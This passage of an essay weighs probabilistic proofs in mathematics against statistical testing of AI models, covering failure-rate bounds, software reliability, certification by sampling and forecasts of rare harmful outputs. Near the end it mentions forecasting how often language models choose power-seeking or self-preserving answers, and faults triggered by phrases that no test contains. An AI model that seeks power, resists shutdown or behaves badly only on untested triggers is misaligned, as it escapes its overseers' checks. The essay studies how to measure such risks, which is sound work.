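Experimental science does not require this. Readers of a physics paper trust that the researchers ran the experiment and got the results they report, and the paper describes the method so that others can repeat it. Easwaran calls this property reproducibility and agrees that probabilistic proofs have it. He claims only to describe the standard that mathematicians apply, and leaves open whether they should apply it. If they accepted reproducibility instead, they might know a great deal more, though the quality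 of their knowledge would be slightly lower.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Jackson thinks the distinction fails. *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (Jackson 2009) starts from the gaps in ordinary proofs. A mathematician can write "since 3/10 < 4/13" without justifying it. One reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals, so they end up with different arguments. If transfer required every reader to reconstruct the author's own argument, ordinary proofs would not be transferable either.

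Easwaran could adopt a weaker requirement, that readers can convince themselves by thinking about what the author wrote. Jackson objects that this begs the question, because it forbids readers to run random trials and so assumes that deduction is the only proper way to check. An author can write that 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1 is prime and that anyone can confirm it with the Miller–Rabin test. The mathematical claim doesn't depend on which bases the author used, which is a historical fact, like which proof of a lemma she thought of first.

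Easwaran had anticipated the suggestion that readers run the test again. He says that a reader who draws new bases goes through different steps, so she does not have the author's proof. He also thinks that she has received evidence rather than an argument. Each line of a computer-generated proof follows from earlier lines, and a reader can check any stretch of it, but molecules in a test tube have no such steps to check.

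These differences are real, but they don't seem to matter to someone who wants to avoid relying on the author. A reader who runs forty rounds on her own computer doesn't rely on the author, and if she started out more doubtful, she can run fifty. Jackson's answer depends on the trial being easy to repeat. Easwaran mentions experiments that are hard or impossible to repeat, such as a chemical analysis that destroys the meteorite, or anything that needs the Large Hadron Collider. Readers then have to trust the report, as they do when an AI company publishes test results that outsiders cannot rerun.

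Fallis (2013), in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, accepts Easwaran's criticism that his earlier work considered only the goals of individuals. He agrees that collective goals are essential to understanding how mathematicians choose their methods, but argues that the goals served by transferability do not explain the complete rejection of probabilistic proofs. A community could prefer transferable proofs wherever it has them and still accept a test that anyone can repeat when it has nothing better.

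### Accepted proofs that turn out to be wrong

Proofs with errors raise another problem for transferability. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls a proof broken if it contains an error that defeats the argument as written and that an expert could not immediately repair. He follows Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell in calling a proof fixable if experts could correct it without developing significant new mathematics.

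Mathematicians accept many proofs that contain fixable errors. Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture contained incorrect statements, but the people who worked through them gave him credit for the theorem. Referees do not usually check every line. The seven mathematicians Line Andersen interviewed mostly asked whether each result looked plausible, then carefully checked the parts that surprised them.

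A broken proof isn't transferable, because its steps alone cannot convince a reader, who first has to find and fix the error. If transferability were required, mathematicians could not accept broken proofs, but evidently they do. D'Alessandro resolves this by splitting the requirement in two. A proof is "evaluable" if any competent reader could in principle check every step, and "impeccable" if it already contains everything an expert needs to recognize it as correct. He thinks mathematicians insist that a proof be evaluable but not that it be impeccable, as long as it is right in outline and the community could repair it.

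Probabilistic proofs still fail on this account, because readers cannot check that a base was drawn at random. D'Alessandro agrees with Fallis about how much error mathematicians tolerate, but still has this reason to exclude the randomized test. Jackson's reply applies here too, since readers can draw their own bases.

The classification of finite simple groups is the standard example of a flawed proof that everyone accepts. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers, and the theorem lists them all: some infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. No one person has followed all of it, and even the people who worked on it believed it contained many errors.

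They were right. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced some 43 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but in 34 places Axiom had to depart from the published record in a noteworthy way.

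The most serious problem was in the 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem itself is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, mostly follows the original proof but avoids the flawed argument. A separate project, *FormaTheoria* (2026), also found errors in standard sources on group theory, including a textbook theorem with a divisor in the wrong place.

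This supports Fallis's premise that mathematicians accept proofs with invalid steps, since they relied for forty years on an argument that used a false assertion. It doesn't show that accepted theorems are less reliable than forty rounds of Miller–Rabin, because that comparison is about false conclusions, and the conclusion here was true. When a composite passes the test, the conclusion is false even though all the calculations are correct.

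Easwaran can point out that the errors came to light because the steps were in print, so anyone with enough patience or computing power could find the bad one. When a composite number passes a randomized test, there is no bad step to find. But a second run would very probably expose the composite within seconds, while the false assertion in the 1986 proof survived for four decades.

D'Alessandro's account fits the case less well after Axiom's repairs. Mathematicians accepted the classification because they thought experts could fix any errors with existing techniques, but the repairs included a new proof of a key theorem, and the project also produced a new result in group theory. D'Alessandro admits that the boundary of "significant new mathematics" is vague, so the old proof may still count as fixable. Even so, mathematicians had better grounds for confidence in the theorem than in its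 proof.

The Lean version does not settle whether the proof is transferable. Easwaran regards computer proofs as a borderline case, and nobody will read 43 million lines. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the classification. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. The post argues that Axiom's success in proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that it is correct. That argument is sensible but inductive, so even though the computer has checked every deduction, people's grounds for thinking that it proved the right theorem are still partly nondeductive.

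A formal proof also doesn't show that the papers behind it were correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translation into Lean can pass the computer's check without matching the written argument. For the classification, Axiom deliberately departed from the written argument because it had to avoid the false step.

### Untested bases as lottery tickets

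A person who draws her own bases doesn't have to trust an author. Hamami argues that even she does not know that her number is prime, and his argument relies on a widely shared view about lotteries. Someone who holds one ticket in a million can be almost certain that it will lose, but most philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. She would hesitate to say outright that it will lose, and if she knew it, she would have no reason to keep the ticket. "This ticket will lose" is the standard example of a lottery proposition, a statement that is very probable on the odds alone.

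Hamami's argument has the following steps:

1. Suppose the tester knows that n is prime, and her only evidence is that n passed the test.
2. She also knows the theorem that a prime has no witnesses.
3. She can deduce that any base b she has not tried is not a witness. Since deduction extends knowledge, she knows this too.
4. But "b is not a witness" is a lottery proposition. Drawing a base is like a lottery in which the witnesses are the winning tickets, and she has only the odds to go on.
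5. Nobody can know a lottery proposition from the odds alone.
6. So the tester does not know that n is prime.

Hamami makes the same point with the urn that is either all white or mostly black. After a long run of white balls, the tester can be nearly certain that the next ball will not be black, but Hamami expects most people to say that she doesn't know this before she draws it. Hamami concludes that the tester doesn't know that all the balls are white either.

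One objection to the lottery comparison is that lotteries have winners, whereas a prime has no witnesses. Hamami answers with an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose. A billionaire gives out a million numbered tickets and then draws one number from a hundred million, so probably nobody wins. A ticket holder who hasn't heard the result still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

The bases differ from the tickets in DeRose's lottery, however, because if any base is a witness, most are. In the lottery, the chance that somebody wins is 1 in 100, which is a million times the chance that any particular ticket wins. But at least three-quarters of a composite number's bases are witnesses, so the chance that n has any witnesses is at most four-thirds of the chance that the next random base is one. Forty rounds therefore provide evidence about all the bases together, which no ticket holder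 has about the tickets. A defender of Hamami can still say that a small chance of error destroys knowledge, whether or not the errors occur together.

Easwaran had already noticed that Miller–Rabin also differs from a lottery because its result depends on whether the number is prime, while a ticket holder has the same evidence whether her ticket wins or loses. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, building on Robert Nozick, makes this kind of dependence central to knowledge and calls it tracking. Roughly, a person tracks a claim when she would very probably believe it if it were true and very probably not believe it if it were false. Alexander Paseau, who defends mathematical knowledge without proof, uses the difference Easwaran noticed to dismiss the comparison with lotteries.

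Hamami accepts that the tester tracks whether n is prime but denies that she tracks whether b is a witness. Suppose n is composite and b is a witness, but she has happened to draw only bases that are not witnesses. She will still believe that b is not a witness. This reply seems to judge the two claims by different standards. If b is a witness, then n is composite and the test would very probably have shown it, so she would very probably not have believed that b is not a witness. Hamami accepts the same calculation for "n is prime". If we instead assume that she has already drawn only non-witnesses, she doesn't track whether n is prime either.

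Hamami has a better reply. If the tester knows that n is prime, she can deduce that her run was not one of the rare runs in which a composite passes, although she has done nothing to check this. Roush rejects a similar deduction in an example by Jonathan Vogel, in which someone leaves ice cubes outside on a very hot day and stays indoors. According to Roush, this person knows only that the ice cubes have very probably melted. Hamami thinks the tester should likewise claim to know only that n is very probably prime. (Easwaran warns that "very probably" then describes the tester's belief. Having passed a test is no more a mathematical property of a number than having been written in red ink.)

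But any fallible source of knowledge allows deductions like this. A person who learns the time from a reliable watch can deduce that the watch is not wrong at that moment, without comparing it with another clock. If that is absurd, it is a problem for most theories of knowledge and not a special defect of randomized tests.

Philosophers can also reject one of the other steps. Hamami knows of only two philosophers, Carolyn Morillo and Baron Reed, who accept that people can know lottery propositions. They can agree with everything up to step 4 and accept that the tester knows n is prime, but they must explain why it seems wrong to say "I know my ticket will lose." Others could deny step 3, since Nozick's original theory did not guarantee that deduction extends knowledge. Roush added that condition.

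Ordinary knowledge often rests on evidence weaker than a million to one, so those who deny that a lottery ticket holder can know her ticket will lose need to explain why the odds are not enough. Hamami considers Sharon Ryan's explanation that the ticket holder also has evidence that her ticket might win, because she knows that some ticket will or may win. Similarly, the tester knows beforehand that Miller–Rabin will sometimes pass a composite, whereas someone who has seen only black ravens has no such reason to expect a white one. But mathematicians also know beforehand that long proofs sometimes fail, and they expected errors in the proof of the classification theorem. If this kind of evidence prevents the tester from knowing that n is prime, it should also have prevented mathematicians from knowing the classification theorem before 2026.

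Martin Smith's account separates the cases better. If a ticket wins or a composite passes, nothing abnormal has happened, and luck is the only explanation. If a theorem with a published proof turns out to be false, a particular step in the proof must be wrong, and people can look for it. Smith holds that evidence justifies a belief only if the belief's being false would need an explanation other than luck. This requirement resembles the wish never to be wrong through bad luck alone, which Fallis found unsatisfying. Smith gives a reason why luck might matter to justification, but he does not answer Fallis's complaint that avoiding luck can mean choosing the method that errs more often.

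Hamami limits his conclusion to knowledge. He allows that after a number passes a test, someone might rationally accept, or even justifiably believe, that it is prime. On Smith's theory, the belief would not be justified. Hamami's argument therefore counts against relying on such a test in a safety decision only if the decision requires knowledge and not just well-founded confidence.

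## What statistical testing can show about an AI system

A developer can estimate how often a model fails by running it on a sample of tasks and counting the failures. The best possible result is no failures. Suppose the model would fail on a fraction p of its future uses, and a tester draws n of those uses independently at random. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which drops to 5 percent when np is about 3. A model with a failure rate of 3/n or more would therefore pass all n tests at most one time in twenty. If a model does pass them all, statisticians say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

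| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 percent | 70 million |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The last column matters because companies test models on far fewer queries than their users send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions every day.

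As with a primality test, the 95 percent describes the procedure. The tester can turn it into a degree of belief only by saying how likely she thought each failure rate was before testing. If she thought all rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the two numbers are nearly equal, and after forty passes she can be 95 percent sure that the rate is below about 7 percent. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

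### Forty passes

A composite number passes forty rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test with a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁰, whereas forty clean tests of an AI model show only that its failure rate is probably below 7 percent. Both results come from the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failing a single test and n is the number of tests.

For the primality test, p is the fraction of bases that are witnesses, which is either 0 or at least 3/4. Forty passes on an AI model rule out a failure rate of 75 percent or more, with the same tiny chance of error. But concerns about a model near release are mostly about much lower failure rates, which no theorem excludes. If a fault appears in one use in a million, forty tests have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of finding it.

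Additional tests therefore raise confidence much faster than they lower the failure rate that can be demonstrated. Going from 95 percent to 99.9999 percent confidence in the same failure rate takes less than five times as many tests, while demonstrating a rate a million times lower at the same confidence takes a million times as many.

The Monier–Rabin theorem relies on the algebraic structure of the bases that fail to expose a composite. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the failures of a large trained model, so one bad answer does not imply many others. Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, contrast software with other engineering, where small changes in conditions usually have small effects. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Software fails because of specific,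 non-obvious combinations of events, so success on two similar inputs doesn't guarantee success on a third.

### Ignoring small faults

Property testing, a method from computer science, guarantees a minimum probability of detection by requiring a test only to distinguish objects that have a property from objects that are far from having it. Suppose a list of a million entries should contain only zeros. Someone who reads 300 random entries will almost certainly miss a single 1. But if at least 1 percent of the entries are 1s, she will find one with a probability of about 95 percent. If the list contains some 1s, but fewer than 1 percent, the test may either accept or reject it.

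Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, apply this idea to simple neural networks that take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. Their main example is a network that should output 0 for every input. Deciding exactly whether a network has this property is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. They call a network far from the property if no change to a small fraction ε of its weights would make it output 0 on all but a tiny fraction δ of inputs.

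The tester samples the network's nodes at random, reads the weights that connect them, and checks whether the resulting small network, with an adjusted threshold, ever outputs 1. It accepts a network that always outputs 0 and rejects one that is ε-far from doing so, with an error probability that the user can choose. The number of weights it reads depends on ε and the error probability, but not on the size of the network.

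Running the network on random inputs can be much less effective. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that are far from always outputting 0 but output 1 so rarely that the expected number of random inputs needed to see a 1 is exponential in n. Their tester rejects these networks because it examines the weights.

The tester may accept a network that gives a disastrous answer, because the network counts as close to correct if changing a few weights would remove that answer. The number of weights that must change is a poor measure of how much harm a fault can do. The tester is also far from practical for large models, since the number of weights it reads grows as 1/ε⁶, which is already a trillion when ε is 1 percent. And δ counts all strings of bits equally, whereas users send some inputs much more often than others. Czumaj and Sohler prove that if the inputs come from an arbitrary unknown distribution,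 the number of readings any tester needs depends on the network's size.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that barely met it would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

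Testing cannot show in advance that software has at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli considered this requirement in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just meets it runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure, and engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

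Engineers also fix the faults they find, so the program improves during testing. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli applied a simple one to a program from an earlier experiment. Its failure probability per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in that experiment, the last fault that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

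Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which engineers can rule out only by testing again.

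Some software is easier to test because people rarely use it. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the aviation target. They add that such slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so the figure is optimistic. A popular language model is at the opposite extreme. Each test takes about as much computing as answering a user's query, so testing as many queries as users will send in a year would take about as much computing as running the service for a year. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that doing so helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

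Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

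Extremely reliable software is still possible. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from the operating records of very many switches, after years of use.

### What prior belief can add

Engineers usually know more about a system than its test results, including who built it, how they built it, and how well similar systems have worked. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor first uses the knowledge to assign a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor then updates them using the test results.

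Littlewood and Strigini first consider an assessor who has no useful prior knowledge. If a program has run for a time T without failing, this assessor's probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours, the program has a 99 percent chance of surviving another ten hours, but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. It must run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of surviving another billion.

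A stronger prior gives a better answer, but most of that answer then comes from the prior rather than the testing. Littlewood and Strigini find that if the goal is even odds of a system surviving a million hours, and engineers will test it for only 1,000, the assessor must essentially have believed in the million hours from the start. They doubt that experience with a development method can justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all of its n previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes would justify 90 percent. Success here means meeting the extreme requirement, which nobody could confirm for the earlier projects without running their systems for a very long time.

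Assigning a probability to every possible failure rate is also difficult, and experts may not have such detailed opinions. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who makes one claim about a system's reliability. Suppose she is 99 percent confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 uses. A cautious assessor can assume the worst case consistent with her claim, in which the system fails once in 100,000 uses if she is right and every time if she is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then about 1 in 100.

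Conservative Bayesian inference extends this reasoning to test results. The assessor uses only the part of the prior that somebody can defend, and chooses the rest to make the final answer as bad as possible. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no faults, and has no opinion about how often it would fail if it had any. The program then passes 1,000 tests. The worst case for the other 10 percent is a failure rate of roughly 1 in 1,000, because a much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests and a much lower one would add less to the chance of failure. The chance that the next use fails is then at most about 1 in 25,000. An assessor who started out thinking all failure rates equally likely would put it at about 1 in 1,000.

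This method still assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use, and that the failure rate stays constant. The assessor also has to justify the 90 percent. A careful proof might do that for a small program, but it is hard to see what would for a language model, since Jones and colleagues found that even queries a model nearly always refuses can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The assessor could instead start from a belief that the failure rate is below some small number, but she would need evidence for that number besides the tests.

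### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

European law requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to show that their products are accurate and robust, but it sets no maximum failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposed a two-stage procedure to fill this gap.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which the system must meet that limit. For a camera, the range might include a certain amount of glare or noise. Levy and Perl insist that these are value judgments, like setting a speed limit, and that the authority should make them publicly before any testing.

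In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Neither needs access to the model's internals. RoMA examines a single input, such as one photograph of a pedestrian:

1. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, all within the permitted range.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer.
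3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it rescales them with a standard formula and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would be high enough to cause an error.

gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as all images with a pedestrian, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error, which it takes from a general theorem called Hoeffding's inequality. The system gets its certificate only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the acceptable failure probability. After an update, the developer has to repeat the procedure.

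The fourth step lets RoMA estimate failure rates far below 3/n. Suppose the wrong answer's score averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model errs when the score exceeds 0.5. This threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal curve the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. A thousand altered copies would be enough to fit the curve, but the highest score among them would typically be only a little more than three standard deviations above the average. The estimate therefore depends on scores following the normal curve far beyond any the tester has seen, and a check on a thousand scores provides little evidence that they do.

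Levy and Perl support RoMA's accuracy by citing an experiment that compared it with Exact Count, a slow method that calculates the true failure rate of a small network. They report that the two differed by less than 1 percent on networks of about 300 neurons from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. But in the original experiment, reported in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), Exact Count failed to finish within 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu networks listed, so there were no true failure rates to compare with RoMA's estimates. The agreement was on six small artificial networks with failure rates between about 10 and 95 percent, where RoMA's estimates were all within one percentage point of the true rate and took about eight minutes each.

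An error of one percentage point is small when the failure rate is 50 percent, but it is ten million times larger than a target of one in a billion. The lowest failure rate in the comparison was 10.6 percent, which RoMA estimated as 9.6 percent. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the method works for the rare failures that a safety certificate is about.

The assumption of a normal distribution also fails for some inputs. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82 percent of the sentences with one version and 75 percent with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates of the share of altered sentences classified correctly were still close,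 at 94.44 and 93.94 percent for the two versions, compared with 94.61 and 93.84 percent when every possible typing error was checked. But without a normal distribution RoMA has no mathematical guarantee, and Levy and Perl accept that it cannot then support a certificate.

They suggest two remedies. The developer can count every case, if there are few enough, or narrow the range of inputs until the scores follow a normal distribution. Narrowing the range could exclude inputs that users actually send, such as those with typing errors. Levy and Perl would require the developer to state which inputs the certificate does not cover.

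The certificate also does not cover malicious inputs. Levy and Perl follow aviation practice in treating failures as random events, and they make no claim about people who search for inputs that cause errors. They also acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow range of inputs where the model fails badly, so an unsafe system could be certified.

Their worked example is an automatic braking system that must fail less than once in a billion hours. It demonstrates the procedure but reports no measurements. The last step of gRoMA would be a serious obstacle in a real attempt, because the margin from Hoeffding's inequality shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. To bring it down to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, the developer would need about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own set of altered copies. If the developer instead counted failures and found none, fewer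 than five billion tests would be enough. Levy and Perl warn that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative, and future versions could use better ones. The first stage of their proposal would be useful with any method of measurement, because a developer cannot show that a system is safe enough until somebody has set the required level of safety.

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a similar goal for robots and self-driving cars. They want to prove that the failure rate, averaged over the situations a system will meet, is below a chosen threshold. Engineers would use formal verification for the situations simple enough to allow it and sampling for all the others. He and colleagues identify three sources of error in the sampling part:

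- The engineers' model of how often each situation occurs may be wrong.
- The sample is finite.
- The system may behave differently in a simulator than on the road.

Running more tests reduces only the error that comes from a finite sample. An upper bound on the failure rate also has to include two other sources of error, and He and colleagues leave open how to calculate tight limits for them. Their paper sets out a research program and reports no accuracy figure.

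### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

He and colleagues also discuss extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses by measuring how closely cars avoid each other and extrapolating to the point where the gap disappears. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, used the same theory to forecast rare behavior in language models.

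A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given query its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by asking the same query many times, or can calculate the chance of one particular harmful sentence directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. A query with a 1 percent chance of a harmful answer and one with a one in a billion chance can both pass a single test, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first was much more likely to fail.

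The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory predicts that these probabilities, suitably transformed, will lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. By fitting and extending this line, the tester can use 1,000 queries to estimate the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts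 must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key ingredient. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

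For rare events, an estimate within a factor of ten is more useful than one within RoMA's one percentage point. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate within a factor of ten lies between one in ten million and one in 100,000, while an estimate within one percentage point could be anything up to 1 percent.

The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study people who change their queries in response to the model's answers. Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the sample, but a billion real queries is a million times as many as 1,000 test queries. They expect the line to continue that far, but checking it would require a billion queries. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty for ordinary software in 1993, pointing out that experiments can compare reliability models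 only at failure rates high enough to observe. A straight line through the ten worst queries also cannot predict a failure with a different cause. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase, and no test query contains it, the test queries will have the same elicitation probabilities as if the fault did not exist.

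## Independent trials and representative tests

Passing n tests without a failure shows that a system's failure rate is probably below 3/n only if two assumptions hold. The tests must be independent, so that the result of one does not change the probability of failure in another, and the tester must draw them from the conditions in which people will use the system. In a primality test, the tester meets both conditions by picking each base at random. Nobody has a list of the prompts that users will send to an AI model next year, so a safety case for the model has to argue that both assumptions hold.

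### A thousand prompts from fifty templates

Testers often produce prompts in bulk by writing a template, such as a request for instructions to make some substance, and filling in different names. Suppose a tester writes 50 templates and makes 20 prompts from each. The 1,000 prompts are not 1,000 independent tests, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse others from the same template.

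Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, which is 0 if the results within a template are independent and 1 if they are always the same. When failures are rare, a correlation of 0.5 means that a model that fails on one prompt fails on each of the others from that template about half the time. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ, n prompts estimate the failure rate as precisely as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones would, a number called the effective sample size. Here it is 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 95.

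Suppose a model passes all 1,000 prompts in a test, 20 from each of 50 templates. Suppose also that it fails on half of the prompts from a bad template and on none from the others. Twenty prompts will almost certainly expose a bad template, but the tester has only 50 chances to include one. Fifty clean templates show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 6 percent of the templates she might have written are bad. The failure rate is then below about 3 percent, roughly the bound she would get from 95 independent tests, whereas 1,000 independent tests would have put it below 0.3 percent.

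Making more prompts from the same templates hardly helps, as these figures for a correlation of 0.5 show.

| Templates | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A tester cannot estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because the results would be the same whatever the correlation is. The tester can estimate it from the results of an older model that failed some of the prompts. The most cautious choice is to count each template as a single test.

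Benchmark scores have the same problem. A reading benchmark may ask several questions about each passage, but the usual standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, treats all the questions as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average score within each passage before squaring them, so mistakes that occur together count for more. On some popular benchmarks, the clustered standard error was more than three times the usual one, so the questions gave no more information about the score than less than a ninth as many independent questions would have.

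Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova warned in 2025 that the usual method is also unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It does worst when a model passes every question, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero. After only forty passes, this would wrongly imply that the model is certain never to fail.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Independence also matters between safeguards. If two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates, so two mediocre safeguards can work very well together. Engineers use this reasoning for hardware, whose parts wear out separately. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed a similar approach for software, called N-version programming. Several people write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses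 the output that most versions agree on. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They asked students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. An earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in the specification. The students worked alone and agreed not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those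 of a version they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of inputs. Given their separate failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures were independent. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. But programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied these faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and concluded that certain inputs are hard to handle correctly, so different programmers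 go wrong on them in different ways.

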